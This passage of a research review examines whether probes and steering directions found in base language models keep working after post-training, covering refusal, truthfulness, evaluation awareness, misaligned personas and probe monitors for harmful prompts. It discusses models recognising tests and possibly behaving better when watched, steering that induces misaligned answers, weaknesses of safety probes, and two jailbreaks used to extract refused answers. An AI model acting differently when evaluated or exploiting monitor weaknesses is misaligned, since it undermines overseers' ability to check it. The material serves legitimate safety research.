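so 0 means no change and 1 means the model is certain that the false statements are true. They used the mirror image of this formula for turning true statements false. In Llama Instruct, the base model's vector had effects between 0.66 and 0.90 on the six sets, and Llama Instruct's own vector had effects between 0.62 and 0.88. The forward test therefore succeeds both for reading truthfulness and for changing the answer.

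One plausible reason truthfulness transfers so much better than refusal is that the task hardly changes between the base and chat models. A base model that sees a few examples can label statements TRUE or FALSE, and a chat model does the same with the same prompt. But Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 21% to 98% with post-training, so post-training was much more likely to alter whatever produces refusal.

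"Truthfulness" here also means only that the direction separates true statements from false ones, and the test doesn't require the model to lie. Post-training could preserve this direction and still change how often the model says things it represents as false. The test therefore doesn't show that a deception probe would transfer equally well.

Factual knowledge showed a third pattern. Du and colleagues replaced a model's activations on a false statement with those from a true one, to find which tokens and layers matter for the answer. These locations were nearly identical in the base and post-trained Llama models, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. When they copied activations from the base model into a post-trained one, the answer nearly always changed as expected, but copying in the other direction often failed. So the post-trained models can still use the base model's representations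 of facts, but have also developed some that the base model can't use. Refusal in Gemma showed the reverse.

### Misaligned personas and backtracking

Some behaviours appear only after further training, yet depend on directions that researchers can find in the base model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect advice. These models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To see what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model. The latent that most strongly controlled this misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original chat model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

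The dictionary was never fitted to a misaligned model, so fine-tuning can't have created this entry. Fine-tuning may still have created other features that a base-model dictionary would miss. The steering experiments used post-trained models, so they show that those models respond to the direction, but not what effect it has in the base model.

Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). A reasoning model backtracks when it interrupts itself to reconsider, often with the word "Wait". The researchers computed a direction associated with backtracking from the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into the same Llama model caused backtracking, but adding it to the base model's activations did not.

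This is good evidence that reasoning training gave a new role to a direction the base model already had. Training must therefore have changed how later computation responds to it. We don't know exactly what the direction represents in the base model. It could be something like uncertainty about the previous step, which a base model can represent without ever writing "Wait". Ward and colleagues suspect that it is only one of several directions involved.

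The assistant's character also has precursors in the base model. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues compared how models represent many characters and found that the main axis of variation measures how close a character is to the default assistant. Pretrained models have the same axis, and in them it favours helpful human types such as consultants and coaches over spiritual ones. This makes sense if post-training builds the assistant partly from the kinds of people that pretraining text describes.

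### Evaluation awareness across the training stages

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model doesn't show which stage of training caused the differences between them. The developers of Olmo 3 published the intermediate checkpoints, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) could compare the base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the final reasoning training that produces the Think model, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters.

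Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, matters for safety because a model could behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues computed a direction for it from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluation. They then checked how well this direction separated ordinary user messages from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

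The direction already separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models, at least at some layers. Separation improved considerably after supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. The direction also changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction had a cosine with those of the later versions of 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, while the directions from the three post-trained versions had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other.

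At a cosine of 0.72, a frozen probe from the base model would keep 72% of the separation between two spherical clusters, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.82. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning would lose almost none of its separation in the later stages. This is consistent with supervised fine-tuning usually changing the weights more than the later stages do.

Part of the improvement after supervised fine-tuning could come from the model's greater familiarity with chat templates. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, which in a chat model belongs to a template that marks where the answer should begin. A base model has been trained on little text in this format, so its activations at that token may contain less information about the conversation. The real messages and the benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that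 these differences are unlikely to explain the separation, because the 16 pairs used to find the direction match in all three respects. Random directions separated the prompts less well, which supports their argument, but a direction found from matched pairs can still respond to style when the test prompts differ in style.

Recognising a test was quite different from mentioning it. Another language model judged that only 0.9% of the 32B base model's answers to 1,000 MASK prompts showed some sign of evaluation awareness. This share rose to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the Think model. For the 7B model, the shares at the same four stages were 0.5%, 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2%. The probe's score on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. Across six models, including Olmo, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of them a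 random direction did at least as well.

The exact rates are unreliable. When the judge scored the same answers from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 3, 57% to 67% of the post-trained models' answers scored above zero, compared with 9% to 15% of the base models' answers. Both scales show a large rise after supervised fine-tuning, but evaluation awareness looks rare on the 0-to-3 scale and common on the 0-to-100 scale.

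Steering tests whether the direction can affect what the models write. Adding the evaluation side of the direction increased the judge's score at every stage, including in the base models. In the 7B model, the effect grew with each stage of training, reaching about 0.7 points on the 0–3 scale. The 32B model did not show this growth, although the paper's abstract describes it as a general result. Its base version had the strongest effect, which was still smaller than the weakest peak among the 7B versions.

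So the base models represent something about evaluation, and can express it when steered. We don't know whether the Think models still depend on the base direction, because the experiments didn't remove it from them. Given the high cosines, the old and new directions probably have a lot in common, but refusal in Gemma shows why that isn't enough to conclude that the later model still uses the old direction. In the invented example above, the two refusal vectors have a cosine of 0.71, almost the same as in Olmo 3 7B, and the later model has stopped using the old one entirely.

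### Is there a separate part of the model for safety?

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) tested whether post-training stores safety in its own small set of directions, and found no such set in five Llama and Qwen models. If there were one, developers could protect those directions during later training and leave everything else free to change.

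One study compared the weights of a base model with those of its aligned version and found the directions in which they had changed most. Some proposed defences treat these directions as the safety subspace. The study then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and measured what share of each new weight change lay in that subspace. The shares were about the same, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the change from harmful training.

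Next, they kept only the part of the new change that lay in the subspace. This preserved more of both the gain in maths and the increase in harmfulness than keeping a random part that made up the same share of the change. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model's behaviour, whatever the training is for.

They also tested the corresponding defence by training on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removing the part of the change that lay in the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths performance. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and lowered maths performance less.

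These results are compatible with the existence of a refusal direction. The main experiments concern changes to weights, and a change spread across general-purpose directions in the weights can still produce one specific direction in the activations. Ponkshe and colleagues also report that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping representations, but a linear probe can still work well when subspaces overlap. For example, two groups of activations could vary along the same 50 directions and differ only by a small, constant shift along a 51st. Their subspaces would overlap almost completely, yet a probe that reads the 51st direction could separate the groups perfectly.

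A direction for refusal or harm in the base model may also affect other abilities, so finding one doesn't mean that the model has a self-contained safety mechanism for post-training to switch on. When Nguyen and colleagues added refusal directions to their Llama models, accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 28.5–35.5% to 0–4%. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable, which they take to mean that safety and general ability are more separate in Gemma. But activation lengths differ between models, so the same steering strength may have been a smaller change relative to Gemma's activations.

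## If the representation stays, what does post-training change?

A model's answer depends on what the model represents about its input and on the readout, the computation that turns this representation into an answer. A probe measures only the representation. Post-training could therefore change a model's answers considerably by changing the readout, while a probe works as before.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares two scores at each layer ℓ. D(ℓ) measures how well a trained linear probe recovers the correct token from the residual stream, and U(ℓ) measures how well the model's own output matrix recovers it from the same vector. The gap D(ℓ) − U(ℓ) estimates how much information is present but not yet available to the model's output.

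Such gaps can be large. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 on a syntax test, while the model's own answers scored 0.792. The model failed mostly on sentences like "Ann promised Bob to leave", where the reader has to work out that Ann is the one who would leave. To find out whether post-training widens or narrows these gaps, we need to ask a base model and its post-trained version the same questions.

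### Who wrote this text?

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 families. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

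Laubrock scored each answer as log P("AI") − log P("human"), so the scores could rank the texts even if a model always answered "human". A negative d′ means human texts tend to get higher AI scores than AI texts. The table's answer figures are averages over the six models, all given the same plain prompt.

| Texts | Probes (median d′) | Base models' answers (mean d′) | Post-trained models' answers (mean d′) |
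|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the classes well, but the models' answers hardly did. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). This drop is small compared with the gap between probes and answers, so post-training mostly widened a gap that the base models already had.

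Some answers were clearly worse than chance. Given one human and one AI newspaper segment, the post-trained Qwen3 gave the human one the higher AI score about 76% of the time. A badly placed threshold can't explain this, because the ranking itself is reversed. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this set were less formal than the students' own. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing.

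Individual results varied a lot around this average decline. The answers got worse in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, but only 8 combinations showed a decline with all three prompt wordings that Laubrock tried. When the question came before the text, the average decline was similar, but two of the six model families no longer showed one.

A classifier that used only word frequencies did about as well as the probes, so these results concern ordinary cues of vocabulary and style. Laubrock's paper is a preprint, and other researchers can't rerun the authorship tests on the same texts because the texts are private, confidential or under copyright. The gap in accuracy between probes and the models' own answers may also shrink in larger models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as naming a word's last letter, and the largest models'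 answers matched the probes' accuracy.

### Swapping layers and tokens between checkpoints

Model stitching can help locate a change between two checkpoints. It runs a prompt through the first ℓ layers of one checkpoint and passes the result to the remaining layers of the other. This is possible because a checkpoint starts out with the same axes as the one it was trained from, and Laubrock's stitched models remained fluent.

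Activation patching swaps states only at chosen tokens, such as those of the text being judged. The researcher runs one checkpoint on a prompt and saves its residual stream after some layer. The researcher then runs the other checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing its states at the chosen tokens with the saved ones. Tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so information about the text has to reach the answer through the tokens that follow it. Patching every token at one layer is the same as stitching at that layer.

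Laubrock applied both methods to OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In both models, the decline on textbook summaries happened during supervised fine-tuning and came from changes to the early layers. Apertus scored −0.50 with its first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the other 24 from the base model. With the reverse combination, it scored 0.59, at least as well as the base model's 0.43. In OLMo 2, fine-tuned versions of the first 6 layers were enough to cause the full decline. If fine-tuning had changed only the final steps of the readout, the upper layers should have determined the score.

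However, −0.50 is much worse than the fine-tuned Apertus model's own score of −0.04, so the hybrid has a problem that neither source model has. Taking only the first layer from the fine-tuned model raised the score to 0.73. Hybrids of the same checkpoints behaved normally when judging facts, but their scores on that task were far from chance, so small disturbances matter less there. The early weights evidently contribute to the decline, but stitching doesn't show that the early layers compute the faulty judgement.

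Patching after layer 16 gave a clearer result. Swapping the states of the text's tokens changed almost nothing, but swapping the states at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between the models. The Apertus base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 with the fine-tuned model's states, and the fine-tuned model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 with the base model's.

By layer 16, though, the question's tokens have gathered information from the text in the layers below, and patching them transfers that information too. When Laubrock repeated the test at other depths, patching in only the fine-tuned model's text states moved the Apertus base model 22–46% of the way to the fine-tuned score at layers 2 to 12. In OLMo 2, this had no effect at any layer. So fine-tuning changed how Apertus represents the text to some extent, at least in the lower layers.

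### Where should a probe read?

Laubrock also trained probes on each base model and tested them on its final version, and vice versa. The loss in d′, compared with a probe trained and tested on the same checkpoint, depended strongly on which tokens the probe read. For probes that read the text's own tokens, the loss was at most 0.10 in 94% of the combinations of model and layer. For probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. A loss of 0.10 would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.89, and a loss of 1.0 would lower it to 0.72.

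The 94% is partly due to a ceiling on d′. With a limited number of texts, d′ has a maximum measurable value, and the probes on the text's tokens reached it in 89% of cases for the textbook summaries and 67% for the newspaper segments. A probe at the ceiling can get somewhat worse without its measured d′ falling. The chat messages are a better test, since d′ there was between 1.30 and 2.48. The largest loss there in any model was still only 0.16.

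Laubrock also standardised each checkpoint's activations using that checkpoint's own mean and spread, an adjustment that a frozen probe in a product wouldn't have. This tests whether the direction survives, but it corrects for shifts and changes of scale that could make a frozen probe less accurate.

New probes fitted at the last token still worked after post-training, but in four of the six families they were less accurate than before on at least one set of texts. In Gemma 3 4B, their score fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries. Post-training therefore reorganised the information at the last token and, in some models, made it harder to recover.

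A probe for a property of the input, such as whether a document is AI-written, should therefore transfer better if it reads the document's own tokens. A probe for what the model is about to do may have to read later tokens. The refusal direction from the Gemma 2 9B base model transferred poorly to the chat version, perhaps partly because it was taken from the last token of the prompt.

### When post-training repairs the answer

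Laubrock found the opposite effect with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." On a public set of 748 pairs of true and false statements, probes at the last token separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. But the OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of only 0.80, and the Apertus base model's had −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest measurable value.

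The base models may have represented whether the city and country belong together, without accounting for the "not". A probe trained on simple statements in the same base model ranked false negated statements above true ones. After fine-tuning, a probe trained in the same way ranked them correctly.

Post-training didn't help where the base models' answers needed no correction. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged the negated statements perfectly, and OLMo 3 became slightly worse after post-training. On affirmative statements about various facts, the base models' answers were already mostly close to what a probe could recover, and post-training changed them little.

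In stitching, the repair of negation depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. Patching results varied by model. At layer 12 of OLMo 2, the fine-tuned model's states at the statement's own tokens transferred 82% of the repair to the base model. They still transferred 75% when the statement came before the question, so those states couldn't have depended on the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation correctly.

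In Apertus, the statement's tokens never transferred more than 23% of the repair. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, they transferred at most 19% and 45%, though these two base models rarely answered "True" or "False". In all four models, the states after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onwards. Laubrock fitted the truth probes only at the last token, so we don't know whether a probe on the statement's tokens would have transferred.

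### What 2,000 labelled judgements can do

The training data may be one reason for the opposite effects. A search of OLMo 2's 939,344 fine-tuning conversations found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a text was AI-written. To test whether examples of judging AI authorship matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 of these conversations. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgements of whether news articles were human or AI-written, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the d′ of the models' answers.

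| Test texts | No added judgements | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training with correct labels greatly improved the answers on three kinds of text but made them worse than chance on chat messages. This seems to be because some cues that mark AI text in news mark human text in chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats the wrong way round. After training with correct labels, the answers on individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Classifiers based only on word or letter patterns in the news predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43.

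This is good evidence that fine-tuning connected the answer to information the base model already represented. It doesn't explain the decline after the official fine-tuning, because the version without added judgements didn't reproduce that decline.

Probes on the text's own tokens transferred to these models with almost no loss. At the last token, the loss on newspaper segments was 0.22 without added judgements, 0.86 with random labels and 2.09 with correct labels. A probe at the answer position may therefore be most at risk when an update trains the model on the same question the probe is used to answer.

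*Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) isolates the readout more strictly by freezing the states that a model stores while reading. The models had to track which object was in which box. When the lines describing the boxes were hidden, leaving only the states stored while reading about a change, three base models answered at most 6% of the questions correctly. Versions trained only to read those frozen states answered 75–100% correctly. Since training couldn't alter the stored states, the information must already have been in them.

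### Does "superficial" mean the last layers?

In Laubrock's stitching results, the weights that mattered were in early layers for authorship and middle layers for negation. These locations don't fit the idea that post-training is a small change near the output, which the superficial alignment hypothesis might suggest.

Even a change in the late layers may depend on earlier ones. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by crossing the lower layers U and upper layers L of a base model B and its successor S. Zhou found the first token on which the two models disagreed and measured Y(U, L), the successor's preferred token's score minus the base model's. The effect of the successor's upper layers is then

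Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_S) − Y(U_B, L_B) is the change in Y when the successor's upper layers replace the base model's on top of the base model's lower layers. Δ_S = Y(U_S, L_S) − Y(U_S, L_B) is the change from the same replacement on top of the successor's own lower layers.

If Δ_S is larger than Δ_B, the new upper layers work better with the new lower ones.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Δ_B averaged 0.76 and Δ_S averaged 2.44, so about two thirds of the upper layers' effect depended on changes in the lower layers. But a change confined to the upper layers can also have a large effect by itself. OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, had a Δ_B of 3.43 and a Δ_S of 3.28 on maths prompts. Its upper layers had about as large an effect on the base model's states, where they multiplied the odds of the new token over the old one by about 31.

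These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned two sets of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, one set with ordinary instructions and the other with invented codes such as "::DAX::". The codes increased Δ_S − Δ_B by 5.56 on average in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the difference was positive in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that a familiar instruction already triggers the right mode in the base model, whereas the lower layers must learn to interpret a new code. All these measurements concern the choice of a single token, so they don't show how a hybrid would behave over a whole answer.

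### Behaviour stored in the prompt

In each attention layer, a transformer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens can use to get information from it. Software usually stores these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped caches between fine-tuned models and their source checkpoints to test whether a new behaviour comes from how the model reads the prompt or how it generates the answer. They trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on three already instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters.

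A source checkpoint usually adopted a fine-tuned model's response habits when it used that model's cache. One source checkpoint answered English instructions in German when it used the prompt states of a version trained to answer in German. Training on bad medical advice made 7.2% of one model's answers misaligned. Its source checkpoint gave no misaligned answers on its own, but 4.8% were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. New abilities mostly didn't transfer. For example, a source checkpoint still couldn't extract records in JSON when it used the cache of a model trained to do so.

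Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were identical in every training example. This agrees with the crosscoder finding that many chat-only latents are active on template tokens. Laubrock's main prompts had no template, yet the change still appeared after the text, so the effect may depend on where the task appears in the prompt. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can act like a learned steering vector, changing the prompt's states to trigger behaviour the source checkpoint can already produce.

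How much a fine-tuned model relies on its prompt states depends on the learning rate. At 0.00001, a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to answer in German stopped doing so when it was given its source checkpoint's prompt states. At 0.0002, 86% of its answers were still in German. Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern at lower learning rates. At the highest rate tested, the fully fine-tuned model almost always answered in German, but its prompt states made the source checkpoint do so only 21% of the time, so the behaviour depended mostly on the weights that generate the answer.

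## Does a probe trained on one model still rank inputs correctly on its successors?

Laubrock standardised each checkpoint's activations separately before testing old probes on them. Tsatsos skipped this step when testing probes for harmful requests. Every number in those probes came from the base model, as it would if a developer left an old probe running.

### Four base models and eight successors

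The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek used distillation to turn each into a reasoning model, and the original developer of each also made a chat model from it.

Tsatsos's 450 prompts are the public set XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts come in ten types, such as figures of speech, definitions and historical events, each with unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos divided the set into eight groups, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth, so no probe was tested on a type of prompt it had been trained on. The results below are averages over the eight splits.

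Each probe's input is the activation at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos picked the layer using only the training groups. All models received the prompts as plain text without a chat template, so a base model and its successors processed identical tokens.

In this table, the old probe was trained on the base model and the new probe on the successor. The angle is how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated.

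| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled | New probe, distilled | Angle | Old probe, chat | New probe, chat | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

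The change in the old probe's AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027. The 95% confidence interval includes zero in all eight cases except the gain on Qwen2.5-14B's chat model, but the intervals are wide enough to allow some real losses. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval extends down to −0.045. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate because the eight splits share most of their training prompts.

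Tsatsos repeated the test on 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal that the probes were not trained on. The old probes' AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on the successors, and it rose on all four chat models.

These changes slightly understate what a developer loses by not refitting the probe, because they compare the old probe's AUC on two different models, and inputs were easier to separate on the successors. A new probe trained on the successor beat the original probe on the base model in all eight cases. Compared with these new probes, the old ones had an AUC 0.006 to 0.033 lower on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the difference ranged from 0.028 higher to 0.060 lower.

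*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also suggests that post-training usually makes probing easier. Newly trained probes made fewer errors on the post-trained Olmo 3 checkpoints than on the base model, whatever the amount of labelled data. With 100,000 labels each, truthfulness probes made 13% to 40% fewer errors on the chat versions of seven Qwen2.5 models than on the base versions. Two newer post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters were exceptions, with probe errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that the paper's trend for base models predicts at that size.

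### Why does a 30° rotation cost so little?

An angle of 30° or 35° sounds like a lot for a probe that depends on a fixed direction. But for round clouds of equal spread, the separation shrinks only by a factor of cos θ. If it starts at d′ = 3, then

AUC = Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) = 0.983.

After a 30° rotation, the separation along the old direction is 3 × cos 30° = 2.60, so

AUC = Φ(2.60/√2) = Φ(1.84) = 0.967.

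The AUC drops only slightly, partly because the cosine falls slowly at first. The cosine is 0.96 at 17° and 0.82 at 35°, and it doesn't reach 0.5 until 60°, where the AUC in this example would be 0.86. The drop also looks small because the AUC is so high, but the share of prompt pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order nearly doubles in the example, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

The cosine compares the old probe with the best probe for the successor, not with its own earlier performance. Suppose the class averages differ by (3, 0) in the base model and by (3, 1.73) in the successor, a rotation of 30°, with a spread of 1 in every direction. The old probe uses only the first entry, so its separation is still 3 and its AUC is still 0.983. A new probe would use both entries and reach a separation of 3.46, or an AUC of 0.993. The old probe gets only 87% of the separation now available (the cosine of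 30°), but it works exactly as well as before. Tsatsos's results look much like this, since the new probes improved while the old ones performed about as well as before.

Tsatsos also measured directly how much of the new probe's separation the old probe kept, by converting AUCs to d′ and dividing the old probe's value by the new probe's. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from their angles. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the scores.

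This explanation is incomplete, because the added 1.73 in the example is also perpendicular to the old probe's weights, yet the share kept is exactly cos 30°. The share is higher only if a new probe gains less from the added component, which happens if both safe and unsafe prompts already vary widely along it. If the spread along the second entry is 5 instead of 1, the best new probe reaches a separation of only 3.02, so the old probe keeps 99% at the same angle. The new probes may also have fallen short of the best possible separation, because each learned several thousand weights from about 400 prompts.

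The fraction of the separation that an old probe keeps may not exceed the cosine in general. The statistical test of whether it does used four numbers, one per model family (p = 0.035). On the chat models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.99 of the separation, which was more than the cosine in two families and less in the other two.

There is no sign that distillation disturbed the safety direction more than other directions. Tsatsos computed 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. Most of them rotated about as much under distillation, and the direction for prompt length rotated more in every family. The angle also did not reliably predict changes in the old probe's accuracy. In the four distilled models, the safety direction rotated by more than 30° and the probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010.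 The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, came with AUC changes of +0.006 and +0.027. An auditor would do better to test the probe on labelled prompts than to measure the angle.

### Do the probes only recognise alarming words?

A probe that only detected words such as "kill" could transfer to a successor model because the successor reads the same words. Its survival would then be weak evidence that a representation of harm had survived. Tsatsos cites work by Wang and colleagues, whose probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and typical phrasing, and simple word-count classifiers did just as well.

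Tsatsos also trained baseline classifiers on the prompt's text alone, using the same eight splits. The best one used counts of three- to five-character sequences and had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models. After transfer, the probes still had AUCs of 0.872 to 0.942. The transferred probes therefore captured more than these classifiers could learn from the text.

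The text classifiers are fairly weak baselines, though. One trained on about 400 prompts can't pick up that "assassinate" and "murder" have similar meanings unless those prompts happen to show it, while a language model has learned this in pretraining. A probe could therefore outperform them by recognising alarming words more flexibly. XSTest makes this harder by putting the same alarming words in both classes, but a probe on the model's initial word vectors, before any layer has combined them, would be a stronger control.

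On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller. The base models' probes had AUCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B the advantage was only 0.03, and the two confidence intervals overlapped.

On OR-Bench, the probes evidently responded partly to the appearance of harm. At the default threshold, where a probe estimates a 50% chance that the prompt is unsafe, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. Their AUC hardly changed, which is possible because scores can move past a fixed threshold without changing order.

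Changing the prompts lowered these probes' AUC far more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUC was 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) found a similar contrast with probes for tool calls, in which a language model passes instructions to other software. A probe had an AUC of 0.986 on its own checkpoint and 0.982 on the next one. On a different dataset, AUC dropped to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the paper recommends a separate probe for each domain.

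A developer who tests an old probe on the new model using only the prompts the probe was built with could therefore find no problem, even if it works poorly on real traffic. The probe would have had that weakness before the update too.

### Predicting answers that a chat model refuses to give

The evidence for transfer extends beyond classifying prompts. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used probes to predict numbers that chat models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The aim was only to predict what the model would say, and many of these questions have no reliable true value.

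The researchers studied the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B. They gave the base models the questions directly. To get answers from the chat models, they used two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. One gave five example answers first, and the other asked the model to play an unfiltered character.

Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base model's activations and answers, applied them unchanged to the chat model's activations, and compared the predictions with the chat model's jailbroken answers. The activations came from the last token of a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. The sentence never mentions IQ or drugs, so a probe can use only what the model associates with the name unprompted.

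They measured success with Pearson correlation. Like AUC, it doesn't change if every prediction rises by the same amount, so it can't show whether the predicted numbers are right. Probes trained directly on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had correlations of about 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. On many attributes, probes trained on the base models predicted about as well on the chat models as the chat models' own probes, with the best results for countries. The base models' probes did clearly worse in several cases, especially for political figures and invented people. In many of these cases the chat model's own probe was also poor, so there may have been little to transfer.

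A failure is harder to interpret here than in Tsatsos's experiment, because the target changes along with the model. A base model's probe is trained to predict that model's answers, so if post-training changed its answers about a politician, the probe would do badly even if the activations were identical. Successes are more informative, since both the representation and the answer had to stay similar. However, Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each probe, so the correlations are somewhat inflated.

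The results also suggest that chat training often leaves the information a model refuses to give where it was in the base model. If so, a chat model that declines to estimate a country's average IQ still represents something close to the estimate its base model would have given. Shrivastava and Holtzman also asked the chat models to compare pairs, again with a jailbreak. The models' rankings of occupations by share of women and by average IQ had correlations above 0.7 with the probes' predictions. This is consistent with the models using the same information as the probes, though a correlation doesn't prove it.

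### At which stage does most of the loss occur?

Tsatsos and Shrivastava and Holtzman compared base models with finished successors, so their results can't show which stage of post-training affected the probes. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous paper under review at ICLR 2027, followed frozen probes through the supervised, preference and reinforcement learning stages of Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. According to Shire and Kim, it compares each frozen probe with one refitted on the same checkpoint, and most of the gap between them appears after the supervised stage.

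This agrees with the results for evaluation-awareness directions in Olmo 3, which changed considerably during supervised fine-tuning and very little afterwards. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern with refitted probes, in tests of how well OLMo 2 7B recalls obligations from its prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. The model's failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58, then to 49 and 48 in the last two stages. Refitted probes show how much information is available at each stage, not whether an old probe could still decode it. But because supervised fine-tuning changes the results of refitted probes so much, it is also a likely stage for an old probe to become less accurate than a refitted one.

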